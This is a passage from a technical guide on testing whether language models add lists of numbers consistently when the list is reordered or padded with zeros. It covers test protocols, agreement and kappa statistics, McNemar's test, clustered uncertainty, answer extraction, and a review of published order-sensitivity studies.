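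A control list of the same length without zeros helps to separate the effect of the zeros from the effect of the added length. A simple way to make one is to split each number in two, so that [34, 58] becomes [20, 14, 31, 27] instead of [34, 58, 0, 0]. The total is still 92. If accuracy on the padded list is lower than on the source list but similar to accuracy on the split list, the model may be treating zeros like any other numbers. If accuracy is lower on the padded list than on the split list, the zeros themselves are causing errors, since the split list requires more adding.

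The other control adds neutral text to the source list instead of zeros, in the same place and with the same number of tokens. If the text changes accuracy as much as the zeros do, the extra tokens are probably responsible.

Neutral text needs to be chosen with care, because some filler lowers accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of animal names, fruits or colours cut Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to nearly zero, as the model abandoned the short answer format and started writing long replies. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that most of the smaller models it covers did much worse on multiple-choice questions with more than 64 special padding tokens. Numbers are also a poor choice in a test of sums, because the model might add them. Dots separated by spaces are probably safest.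 They worked about as well as counting in both Greenblatt's and Brauer and colleagues' experiments, but a short trial on the model being tested is still worthwhile.

### Choosing the length

The test is most informative at list lengths where the model gets roughly 30% to 80% of the source lists right. If it gets nearly all of them right, its answers agree automatically and the test can't detect much, while a model that gets nearly all of them wrong has little accuracy to lose when the list changes.

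Greenblatt's problems suggest a starting list length for tests where the model answers immediately. The best model in the table got 53% right with six to eight integers, although those problems also included multiplication and division. Plain sums should be easier, and testing newer models may require much longer lists.

A pilot run can find the right range of list lengths. The tester might try 50 lists at each of 4, 8, 16 and 32 numbers, then test more lengths between those where accuracy falls. An accuracy of 50% measured on 50 lists has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough for choosing lengths. Doubling the length can skip the useful range if accuracy drops as sharply as it does in counting, though accuracy usually declines more gradually on lists of different numbers.

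The main run should use new lists and keep all of them, whether or not the model gets the original order right. Keeping only the lists it got right in their original order exaggerates the effect of a change. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting any version of any list right. On the selected lists, the original order scores 100% by construction and the reversed order scores 70%, which looks like a 30-point drop, but running the original order again would also give 70%.

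### A small protocol

The following design uses 8,000 calls to test reordering and padding. It includes eight versions of each list: the source list, five reordered or padded variants, and the two controls. The table shows them for [34, 58, 21, 67], whose sum is 180. A real test would use lists of the length found in the pilot.

| Version | List | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 34, 58, 21, 67 | Baseline |
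| Reversed | 67, 21, 58, 34 | Order |
| Shuffled | 58, 67, 34, 21 | Order |
| Zeros at the start | 0, 0, 0, 0, 34, 58, 21, 67 | Padding |
| Zeros at the end | 34, 58, 21, 67, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Padding |
| Zeros at random | 34, 0, 58, 0, 0, 21, 67, 0 | Padding |
| Split numbers | 20, 14, 31, 27, 9, 12, 40, 27 | Control for list length |
| Source and dots | 34, 58, 21, 67 followed by dots | Control for extra tokens |

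1. Choose the mode and find a suitable length with a pilot run.
2. Draw 200 new lists of two-digit numbers and write all eight versions of each. Save the resulting 1,600 prompts, so that every repeat uses the same shuffle and the same zero positions.
3. Check the tokens, and match the number of dots to the length of the added zeros and separators.
4. Send each prompt five times, at temperature 0 if the model allows it. This makes 200 × 8 × 5 = 8,000 calls. Mix them in random order, so that a busy period or a model update doesn't affect one version more than the others, and turn off any cache that returns stored replies.
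5. Save the full reply, the extracted answer, the number of reasoning tokens, the model version and the time of each call.

The script should also check for error messages inside replies marked as successful. For two models in Dai and Fan's study, the provider returned an error whenever the instructions required a bare integer, but labelled the response a success. A script without this check would have recorded an empty answer from the model.

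A run with immediate answers uses 1.2 million tokens, at about 150 tokens per call. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning each time, the same run uses about 17 million, so a tester on a small budget may want to use fewer lists when the model reasons first.

One shuffle per list is enough to estimate how often a random reordering changes the answer across the 200 lists, but it can't show whether a particular list has a rare order that the model gets wrong. To look for such orders, the tester could run a few dozen shuffles of each of 20 lists from the set.

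## Scoring accuracy and agreement

Suppose a tester has N source lists and has given the model m versions of each, counting the source list as one. Let sᵢ be the true sum of list i, and aᵢⱼ the model's answer to version j of that list. An expression in square brackets, such as [aᵢⱼ = sᵢ], equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Four measures cover most of what the answers can show:

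- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (1 / Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ [aᵢⱼ = sᵢ]
- Agreement is the share of pairs of answers to the same list that equal each other, right or wrong: (2 / (N m(m − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ﹤ₖ [aᵢⱼ = aᵢₖ]
- The one-answer share is the share of lists that get the same answer in every version: (1 / N) Σᵢ [aᵢ₁ = aᵢ₂ = … = aᵢₘ]
- The all-right share is the share of lists that get the right answer in every version: (1 / N) Σᵢ [aᵢ₁ = aᵢ₂ = … = aᵢₘ = sᵢ]

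Subtracting the all-right share from the one-answer share gives the share of lists that the model gets wrong in the same way every time.

Goliakova and colleagues proposed the all-right share for multiple-choice questions, calling it "worst accuracy", because average accuracy is ambiguous. A model that averages 50% may answer half the questions correctly in every order, or it may have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

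Even high accuracy doesn't determine how often a model gets every variant of a list right. Suppose a model gets 95% of answers right and each list has ten variants. If errors are independent, the model gets all ten variants right for about 60% of lists (0.95¹⁰). That share rises to 95% if every list with an error has all ten variants wrong, and falls to 50% if no list has more than one error.

The one-answer and all-right shares can fall but not rise as the tester adds versions, so they can be compared only between tests with the same number of versions. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on whether an item belonged to a set of three or four, using every order of the set. The share of questions with inconsistent answers was much higher than the error rate, partly because a four-item set has 24 orders and a single different answer makes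 the question inconsistent. Agreement between pairs doesn't have this problem, because adding random orders doesn't change it on average.

### A worked example

Imani and Palangi printed 20 answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct to sums of five ones and some zeros. The right answer is always 5.

| Position of the zeros | Answers | Accuracy | Agreement within the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 6, 6, 7, 5, 6 | 20% | 0.3 |
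| Middle | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Start | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0% | 1 |
| Random | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0% | 1 |

Two of the 20 answers are right, so accuracy is 10%. Each row's five answers form ten pairs. In the first row, the three 6s form three matching pairs, so agreement is 0.3. The average agreement over the four rows is 0.725.

Agreement across variants is the fraction of answer pairs from different rows that match. Each of the six pairs of rows gives 25 answer pairs, for a total of 150. The start and random rows match in all 25 pairs, the end row matches each of them in 15, and the end and middle rows match once, on the answer 5. Agreement is therefore 56/150 ≈ 0.37.

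The start and random variants are perfectly consistent and always wrong, so agreement should be reported alongside accuracy. Agreement is much lower across variants than within them, which suggests that the position of the zeros matters. However, Imani and Palangi don't say what the five answers in each row are. The 0.725 measures how stable the model is when nothing changes only if those answers are repeats of one prompt, rather than answers to lists with different numbers of zeros.

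A tester could instead check only whether two answers are both right or both wrong. Mistral's agreement across variants would then be 122/150 ≈ 0.81, because two different wrong answers, such as 4 and 6, would count as agreeing. Comparing the answers themselves is therefore better for measuring invariance, although right-or-wrong scoring makes it easier to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

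### Two reference levels for disagreement

Suppose reversing a list changes whether the model's sum is correct for 11% of lists. Whether that is a lot depends on two other rates.

The lower reference level, or floor, is the disagreement between two runs of the same prompt. The upper one is the disagreement between unrelated lists of equal difficulty. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the formula for chance agreement in a comparison of human and machine vision. Two independent observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ are both right or both wrong with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If both accuracies equal p, they disagree with probability:

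2p(1 − p)

If a model has a probability of p = 0.9 of summing each of two versions of a list correctly, and its errors are independent, exactly one of the two answers is correct 18% of the time. High accuracy therefore guarantees high agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are independent.

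Suppose a model with 90% accuracy has a floor of 4% and disagrees with itself on 11% of lists after reordering. A simple index places the 11% between the two reference levels:

(11 − 4) / (18 − 4) = 0.5

Order therefore accounts for half of the possible range. This index is an illustration, not an established statistic, and it is imprecise for small tests because 4% of 200 lists is only eight lists.

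The established measure is Cohen's kappa, which Geirhos and colleagues use under the name error consistency. It is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, κ is (0.96 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.78 for repeated prompts and (0.89 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.39 for reordered lists, so reordering halves it. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two sets of answers are equally accurate, the second looks as if a share κ of it were copied from the first and the rest filled in independently. They also show that κ is unstable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, and undefined when both sets of answers are perfect.

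If scoring compares exact answers and two wrong answers never match, the upper level becomes 1 − p², the probability that independent answers to the same list differ. This is 19% for p = 0.9, close to the 18% above, but 75% instead of 50% for p = 0.5.

The noise floor should be on the same scale as the rate it is compared with. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tool-calling tasks and reported that harmless changes to the prompt caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning it. But the figures for prompt changes appear to describe single outcomes, while those for reruns describe averages over 150 tasks, which vary about √150 ≈ 12 times less. On a common scale, the ratios would be roughly 1 to 5. In a test of sums, a tester who compares single answers across list orders should also use single answers, not majority votes,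 to measure the floor.

A model whose answers change more when a list is reordered than when the same prompt is repeated may be sensitive to any change in the prompt, not to order in particular. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that swapping the patient's gender in medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. In another experiment, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when the researchers compared them with paraphrases. Paraphrases that changed more tokens also changed more answers.

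A tester can add a similar control by rewording the request and keeping the list the same. If this changes as many answers as reordering does, the model is probably sensitive to wording and layout in general. The reordering failures are still errors, since reordering doesn't change the sum, but a fix aimed only at order may not be enough.

### A preference for one order

A model can be inconsistent without doing better on one order than on another. To separate the two, the tester counts the lists that the model gets right only in the original order (b) and those that it gets right only in the reversed order (c). McNemar's test uses just these two numbers:

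(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Here are two invented models, each tested on 200 lists:

| | Right only in original order | Right only when reversed | Lists that change | Difference in accuracy | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30 | 12 | 42 | 9 points | 7.7 |
| Model D | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 points | 0 |

Model C does better with the original order. Model D does no better with either order, but it is less consistent than Model C, with 60 lists that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A tester who looked only at average accuracy or McNemar's test would conclude that order doesn't affect Model D. Neither measure shows when a model gives two different wrong answers for the same list, so the tester should report agreement as well.

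In tool-calling tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 80.7% right with extra whitespace removed from the request and 81.7% right with labels around the request. The standard deviation they report for this comparison implies that 32 of 750 paired results changed, 20 in one direction and 12 in the other, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios. They advise against the exact version, which is too cautious and misses real differences. They recommend either the formula above, which slightly exceeds its 5% false-alarm rate in some cases, or a "mid-p" version, which didn't exceed it in any scenario. For Model C, the exact version gives p = 0.008 and the mid-p version 0.005, so the choice doesn't change the conclusion, but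 it matters more when only ten or twenty lists change. Some studies still use the exact version, including *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026). That study also uses Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions and would suit a test with several orders.

McNemar's test doesn't show how much of the change in outcomes would have happened with the same prompt. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that the test treats each outcome as fixed, although a repeated run might give a different one. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a repeated run with unchanged prompts. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in the first run and 8 in the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18.

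### Uncertainty when versions share a list

The protocol in the previous section produces 8,000 answers from 200 source lists. Treating these answers as independent would greatly overstate the precision of the results, because a list that is hard in one version is probably hard in the others too.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for how much the required sample size grows when items come in groups of average size g with a correlation of ρ within each group:

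1 + (g − 1)ρ

In the protocol, each list has 40 answers. If the correlation between answers to the same list is 0.5, the variance of the accuracy estimate increases by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5, so the 8,000 answers are equivalent to about 390 independent ones. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is then about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if all the answers were independent.

The simplest solution is to calculate one number per list and treat the lists as the observations. To compare two orders, let dᵢ be the model's accuracy on list i in the reversed order minus its accuracy in the original order, averaged over repeats. With d̄ as the average of these differences, the standard error is:

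√( Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (N(N − 1)) )

For Model C, the 9-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. Comparing versions of the same list removes much of the noise from some lists being harder than others.

A bootstrap is easier than a formula for calculating a confidence interval for agreement, whether measured by κ or the index above. The tester draws 200 lists at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers for each, and recalculates the measure. The tester repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Resampling single answers instead of whole lists would repeat the original mistake. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups.

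McNemar's test has the same problem when each list has several repeats. Suppose Model C gives identical answers in all five repeats. Pooling them turns 30 against 12 into 150 against 60, and the statistic rises from 7.7 to 38.6 without any new information. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, faced this when patients and relatives answered many questions each, and used a correction by Durkalski. If list i has nᵢ pairs, of which bᵢ favour one order and cᵢ the other, the corrected statistic is:

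( Σᵢ (bᵢ − cᵢ)/nᵢ )² / Σᵢ ( (bᵢ − cᵢ)/nᵢ )²

For the five identical repeats, this gives 7.7 again.

Repeats help when answers vary between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise from the model's varying answers and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeats reduces only the noise from varying answers, which was usually the larger of the two when Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, five repeats cut the variance of the average score by 53%, and unlimited repeats would cut it by only 67%. After about five repeats, testing new lists is more useful than repeating the same ones.

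Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can also change the average score. The protocol uses temperature 0 where possible, so its results may not hold for a chatbot that runs at a higher temperature.

### Getting the answer out of the reply

A script has to find the model's answer in each reply, and if it picks out the wrong text, the model can appear to have made the mistake. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes a common rule for scoring multiple-choice questions, which takes the last capital letter in the reply as the answer. On long replies, the rule picked up letters from ordinary prose, and three systems scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

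The worst scoring mistakes are those that depend on the version of the list. Suppose the model replies "34 + 58 + 21 + 67 = 180" and the script takes the first number as the answer. It records 34 for the source list and 67 for the reversed list, so a model that is always right appears inconsistent. If the script takes the last number instead, it records 0 for "The total is 180, since the zeros add 0", a reply that only a padded list would get. Asking for the answer in a fixed format, such as a final line containing only the number, avoids most of these problems. The script should also treat 1,234 and 1234 as the same integer.

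Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured agreement between runs separately for the full text and the extracted answer. On one task, GPT-4o wrote identical text in all ten runs for 46% of questions, but gave the same answer for 99.6%. Researchers testing sums should compare the extracted answers, and check by hand a random sample of replies from every version of the list. Checking only the disagreements would miss cases where the extraction script made two different answers look the same.

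A reply without a usable answer should count as wrong, and two such replies should not count as agreeing. Hergert and colleagues also counted unclear replies as wrong, but these made up only 0.14% of their data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, malformed output caused 30% of one model's failures and less than 1% of another's.

### The size and last digit of errors

Right-or-wrong scoring counts 179 and 1,800 as equally bad answers to a sum of 180. The error, which is the answer minus the true sum, shows how far off an answer is and in which direction. The average size of Mistral's error was between 0.8 and 1 for every position of the zeros, but its answers were mostly too low with zeros in the middle and mostly too high with zeros elsewhere. An answer of 6 could come from counting the elements of a list with one added zero. Counting can't explain the answers of 4, since every list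 had at least five elements.

For longer lists, the median size of the errors is a better summary than the mean, which a single very large error can distort. The tester can also record how often a wrong answer has the right last digit. Random guesses would have the right last digit about 10% of the time, so a much higher share suggests the model added the units correctly and made its mistake in a higher column, for example by missing a carry.

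An answer that is too low by exactly one of the numbers in the list, such as 146 instead of 180 for [34, 58, 21, 67], suggests that the model skipped that number. This is good evidence for short lists but weaker for long ones, where a chance match is more likely. With 20 random two-digit numbers, an error between 10 and 99 has about a 20% chance of matching at least one of them. The errors on other orders of the same list can help rule out a coincidence.

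## What has been measured when the order changes

The main evidence on ordinary sums comes from two studies, and neither used more than three numbers at a time. Other researchers have reordered the items in a set, the sentences of a word problem or the rows of a table. Their results show how sensitive language models can be to order, but they are only indirect evidence about addition.

### Sorted and reversed sums

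In 2023, Krubiński tested five open models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 66 billion parameters, and OpenAI's larger davinci-002. The models added two three-digit numbers, added three two-digit numbers and multiplied two two-digit numbers, with 2,000 problems for each task. Every prompt gave three solved examples before the problem, and the models answered immediately.

| Order of the numbers | Average accuracy |
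|---|---|
| Random in the examples and the problem | 20.62% |
| Sorted the same way in both | 20.52% |
| Sorted one way in the examples and the other way in the problem | 20.88% |

These averages are nearly equal, but they include multiplication and several models that got almost everything wrong. Even the 66-billion-parameter model was right less than 10% of the time, and a model that fails every problem scores the same in any order. The result for davinci-002 is more informative. That model got about 99% of the sums right in every version, so at most about 2% could have been right in one version and wrong in another.

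Krubiński repeated the test on four newer models, which were accurate enough for differences to show.

| Model | Random | Sorted the same way | Sorted opposite ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 57.5% | 59.9% | 56.4% |
| LLaMA 13B | 71.0% | 72.9% | 68.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.2% | 70.9% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 78.3% | 77.4% | 77.2% |

The 4-point gap for LLaMA 13B is too large to be chance. Each score is an average over ascending and descending lists, so the last two columns cover the same problems and differ only in whether the examples run in the same direction as the problem. LLaMA 13B therefore seems to do better when a problem looks like its examples. The gap doesn't show whether the model does better on ascending or descending lists, because the averaging would hide that difference. Krubiński also didn't report how often the answer to a particular sum changed.

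Parentheses had a larger effect than order. On sums of three numbers, davinci-002 got 99.2% right without parentheses, 95.8% with the last two numbers in parentheses and 75.8% with the first two in parentheses. Krubiński suggests tokenization is the reason, since the third version took seven tokens on average and the other two took six.

Changes in the number tokens can't be the whole explanation. LLaMA 7B splits numbers into single digits, so parentheses don't change their tokens, yet its accuracy still fell from 53.6% to 3.8% and 6.2%. The solved examples had no parentheses, so these drops may again come from a mismatch between the examples and the problem.

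### 50,000 pairs in both orders

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to A + B and B + A for 50,000 pairs of numbers between 0 and 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. They prompted the models to think step by step, so these are not immediate answers.

Each sum was run ten times. A pair of orderings counted as a violation if the model got one right and the other wrong in at least five runs or, by a stricter standard, in all ten. The larger models were run only at temperature 0.7.

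| Model | Temperature 0, at least 5 runs | Temperature 0, all 10 | Temperature 0.7, at least 5 runs | Temperature 0.7, all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11,918 | 4,783 | 1,678 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13,324 | 4,546 | 3,232 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7,442 | 3,402 | 3,961 | 151 |
| Llama 3 70B | – | – | 5,402 | 432 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 4,546 | 253 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 5,086 | 1,771 |
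| Qwen2.5 72B | – | – | 812 | 25 |

The paper's text and table don't fully match. According to the abstract, violations occur in up to 20% of cases, but 13,324 pairs is 27%. The text also gives counts of 4,243 and 52, which are not in the table but are the averages of the three small models in its two "all 10" columns. The number 4,546 appears for two different models, which may be a copying error.

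The best evidence that order matters is in the last column, which counts the pairs where a model got the same version right and the other wrong in all ten runs. Suppose order had no effect on a pair, so the model had the same chance q of getting either version right. It would then get the first version right and the second wrong with probability q(1 − q) in a single run, which is at most 1/4, and with probability at most (1/4)¹⁰ in all ten runs, or about one in a million. Counting both directions, we would expect fewer than 0.1 such pairs among the 50,000 by chance. Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771, or 3.5%, and Qwen2.5 7B had 151.

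For those pairs, swapping the numbers changed the result. But Yan and colleagues did not test reworded prompts as a control, so the models may be sensitive to any change in the prompt.

Yan and colleagues also note that the larger Llama models sometimes had more violations than the smaller ones, but this doesn't show that larger models are worse at commutativity. A small model's errors at temperature 0.7 vary a lot between runs, so few pairs fail the same way in five runs out of ten. Llama 3.1 8B had four times as many violations at temperature 0 as at 0.7. A large model that repeats its answers more reliably will reach the threshold for a violation more often, even if order affects it less.

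### Are the two orders unrelated?

The counts at temperature 0 are so high that getting one order right may not make a model any more likely to get the other right. If the two results were independent, a model with accuracy p on both orders would get exactly one of them right in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs, split evenly between the two orders.

| Model | Accuracy | Violations reported | Expected if independent, one direction | Expected if independent, both directions |
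|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 11,918 | 11,046 | 22,093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 13,324 | 12,278 | 24,556 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0% | 7,442 | 7,055 | 14,110 |

The caption of the paper's table describes counting only cases where the model gets A + B right and B + A wrong. On that reading, the reported numbers are 5% to 9% above what independence predicts, so getting one order right would be practically unrelated to getting the other right. That would be extreme inconsistency, and it could happen even if neither order were easier.

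The prediction assumes that all sums are equally difficult, but Qwen2.5 7B got 99.6% of two-digit sums right and only 57.7% of 20-digit sums. Easy sums tend to be right in both orders, which lowers the expected number of violations. Using Qwen's accuracy at each length, and giving every length equal weight, lowers the prediction by about 12%. If the reported counts cover one direction, they should therefore be lower than those in the table, but they are higher. The count for Llama 3.1 8B even exceeds 12,500, the most that p(1 − p) can give for 50,000 pairs at any accuracy.

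The paper's text defines a violation as one order right and the other wrong "or vice versa", so the reported counts more plausibly include both directions. If they do, they are 53% to 54% of what independence predicts, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.46. Some of the agreement between orders comes from short sums being easier than long ones.

Even so, the models were very inconsistent. Assuming Qwen2.5 7B was equally accurate in both orders, when it got one order wrong, it got the other right about 44% of the time.

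These are rough estimates. The accuracies probably come from runs at temperature 0.7 and the violations from runs at temperature 0. Some violations are also noise, because fewer than half occurred in all ten runs. The table doesn't separate the two directions, so it can't show whether models do better when the larger number comes first, for example.

### Letters instead of digits

In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced each digit with a letter, so that 1996 + 126 became "dcce + dae". The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters and included two worked examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.81% with digits to 7.51% with letters, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 98.92% to 16.14%.

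The researchers conclude that the models match familiar patterns instead of applying the rules of addition. The drop does show that the models' skill depends heavily on ordinary digits. But a tokenizer may merge several letters into one token, which makes it harder to line up the columns, and the model also has to look up every step in an unfamiliar table. The failure is less severe in some models than in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, still got 55.99% right, compared with 99.16% for digits.

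### Every order of a small set

Hergert and colleagues tested the effect of order on set membership more thoroughly than anyone has tested it on sums. They asked each model 8.7 million questions, such as whether "apple" belongs to a set of four fruits, using 22 sets and 2,880 ways of writing the prompt. The models had to answer with a single word, and the software always picked the most probable token.

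Average accuracy was 98.6%, ranging from 94.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5 32B. For a few percent of the questions, the answer changed with the order. For example, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that "East" isn't in the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades), but got it wrong when Clubs and Spades were swapped.

Writing the question as Python code reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With simple code, some models did worse on sets of numbers than on sets of words. The models also made different mistakes, so an order that one model gets wrong isn't necessarily hard for the others.

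A membership question is easier than a sum because the model only has to find one item, while a sum depends on all of them. These errors therefore suggest that an immediate sum could also change with order, even for a short list, but we can't infer from them how often this happens.

### Reordered word problems

Order can matter in word problems because the solution may require using the facts in a certain order, and a model that works through the text from start to finish may use them in the wrong order. This doesn't apply to a bare list, which can be summed in any order.

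Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, rearranged the sentences in 220 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They kept the last sentence, usually the question, in place and checked that the correct answer stayed the same. In one problem, a man withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills and loses 10 of them on the way home. The rewritten version mentions the loss only at the end. All four models solved the original, but in the new version they subtracted the 10 bills last and got the wrong answer.

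The paper gives each model's accuracy on all 220 problems and on those the model had solved in the original order. Readers can use these figures to calculate how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

| Model | Original | Reordered | Right only in the original order | Right only when reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
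| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

Gemini's accuracy fell by 11 points, but its result changed on 65 problems, or 30%. Without repeated runs of the original problems, we can't tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway.

The drops are probably larger than random reordering would cause, because Chen and colleagues used a program to help with the rewriting that tried different orders until a model got one wrong. They could keep that order if it didn't change the correct answer. Their results show that harmful orders exist, but not how common they are.

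Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, used GPT-4o to rewrite mathematics problems so that the facts appeared either in the order the solution uses them or in reverse. The solution's order generally helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reverse order did less harm than might be expected, and GPT-4o did slightly better on reversed competition problems than on the originals. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the order made only a marginal difference to the most common answer over repeated attempts.

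The rewriting changed the wording as well as the order, so comparing the two rewritten versions is safer than comparing either with the original. A model can add a list of numbers in the order they appear, so any order can serve as the solution's order. If Zhou and colleagues' explanation is right, reordering should harm step-by-step addition less than it harms word problems.

Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reordering*, moved groups of words within each sentence instead of moving whole sentences. They used Hindi and Malayalam, in which word order is fairly free, and made five random reorderings of 1,319 GSM8K problems. In Hindi, with a request to reason step by step and no examples, all six models did worse:

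| Model | Original | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 64.6% |
| Param-2 17B | 67.3% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.6% | 25.4% |

The size of the drop depended on the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B lost 31 points without examples but only 8 with three solved examples. The experiment limited replies to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some of the reasoning. If reordered questions led to longer replies, this limit would have exaggerated the drop.

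The most common error was matching a quantity to the wrong person or thing. Unusual word order makes that mistake easier, even for human readers, but a bare list doesn't attach quantities to people or things. This study is therefore better evidence about how models read sentences than about how they add.

### Function rules and tables

Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, used a task with less language. The prompt lists rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with rules that aren't needed, and asks for G(F(3)). Tao tested 16 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 problems in each of three settings, using the same 50 orders for every problem in a setting. This design could show how often an answer changes with order, but Tao was mainly interested in how models represent order internally and reports only accuracy averaged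 over all 50 orders.

Tables are closer to everyday sums, since people often ask for the total of a column. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that randomly shuffling a table's rows and columns sometimes makes a model answer incorrectly. They also developed a method that searches for the most harmful arrangement. Trying every arrangement is impractical, because a table with eight rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion. As with the rewritten word problems, this search shows the worst case rather than the effect of a typical shuffle.

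In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) moved the rows containing errors, such as missing or impossible values. They asked three models to find every faulty row that could affect the answer to a question. The table shows how often the models found all of them without using code.

| Model | Faulty rows near the start | Faulty rows near the end |
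|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |

Each percentage covers 60 questions, with the other rows in three different orders. Spreading the faulty rows out instead of keeping them together lowered the success rate by a further 8 to 16 points. Position had a smaller effect when the models could inspect the table with Python.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether totals changed. But if a model has to leave out faulty values before adding up a column, and it detects a faulty value only when that value is near the end of the table, moving the value could change the total even if the addition is correct.

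### What is missing for current models

Nobody appears to have published a 2026 test in which frontier models add the same list of different numbers in several orders. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) includes a recent model, GPT-6 Luna, and changes the order of rows and columns. It also repeats identical requests to measure how often answers change when the input stays the same, a check most of the other studies lack. But its tasks are classifying rows, checking statements against tables and detecting anomalies, not adding numbers.

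The closest result for sums comes from Dai and Fan, who tested models on long series of additions and subtractions. Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors at 320 amounts when it could reason first. Dai and Fan didn't reorder the series, but any effect of order on such a model would have to appear in longer lists or in immediate answers. The violation rates of 15% to 27% for two-number sums come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters released in 2024, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

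## Making the answer independent of order and padding

Several remedies can make a model's sums more consistent, but few of them make the sums correct.

| Remedy | Same answer for every variant? | Right answer? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the list and drop the zeros | Yes, apart from variation between runs | Not guaranteed | A short program |
| Vote over several orders | Only with every order, or with a fixed set of prompts | Not guaranteed | One call per order |
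| Add sublists first | No | Not guaranteed, but more likely | Extra calls |
| Have the model run code | Yes, if it copies the list and the result correctly | Yes, on the same condition | A tool and some checks |
| Train on reordered and padded versions | Not guaranteed, but more likely | Not guaranteed | Training data and computing time |
| Change the architecture | Yes for order, no for zeros | Not guaranteed | Fine-tuning and access to the weights |
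| Build in exact addition | Yes, within the limits of the method | Yes, within the same limits | Special training or added components |

### Rewriting the list

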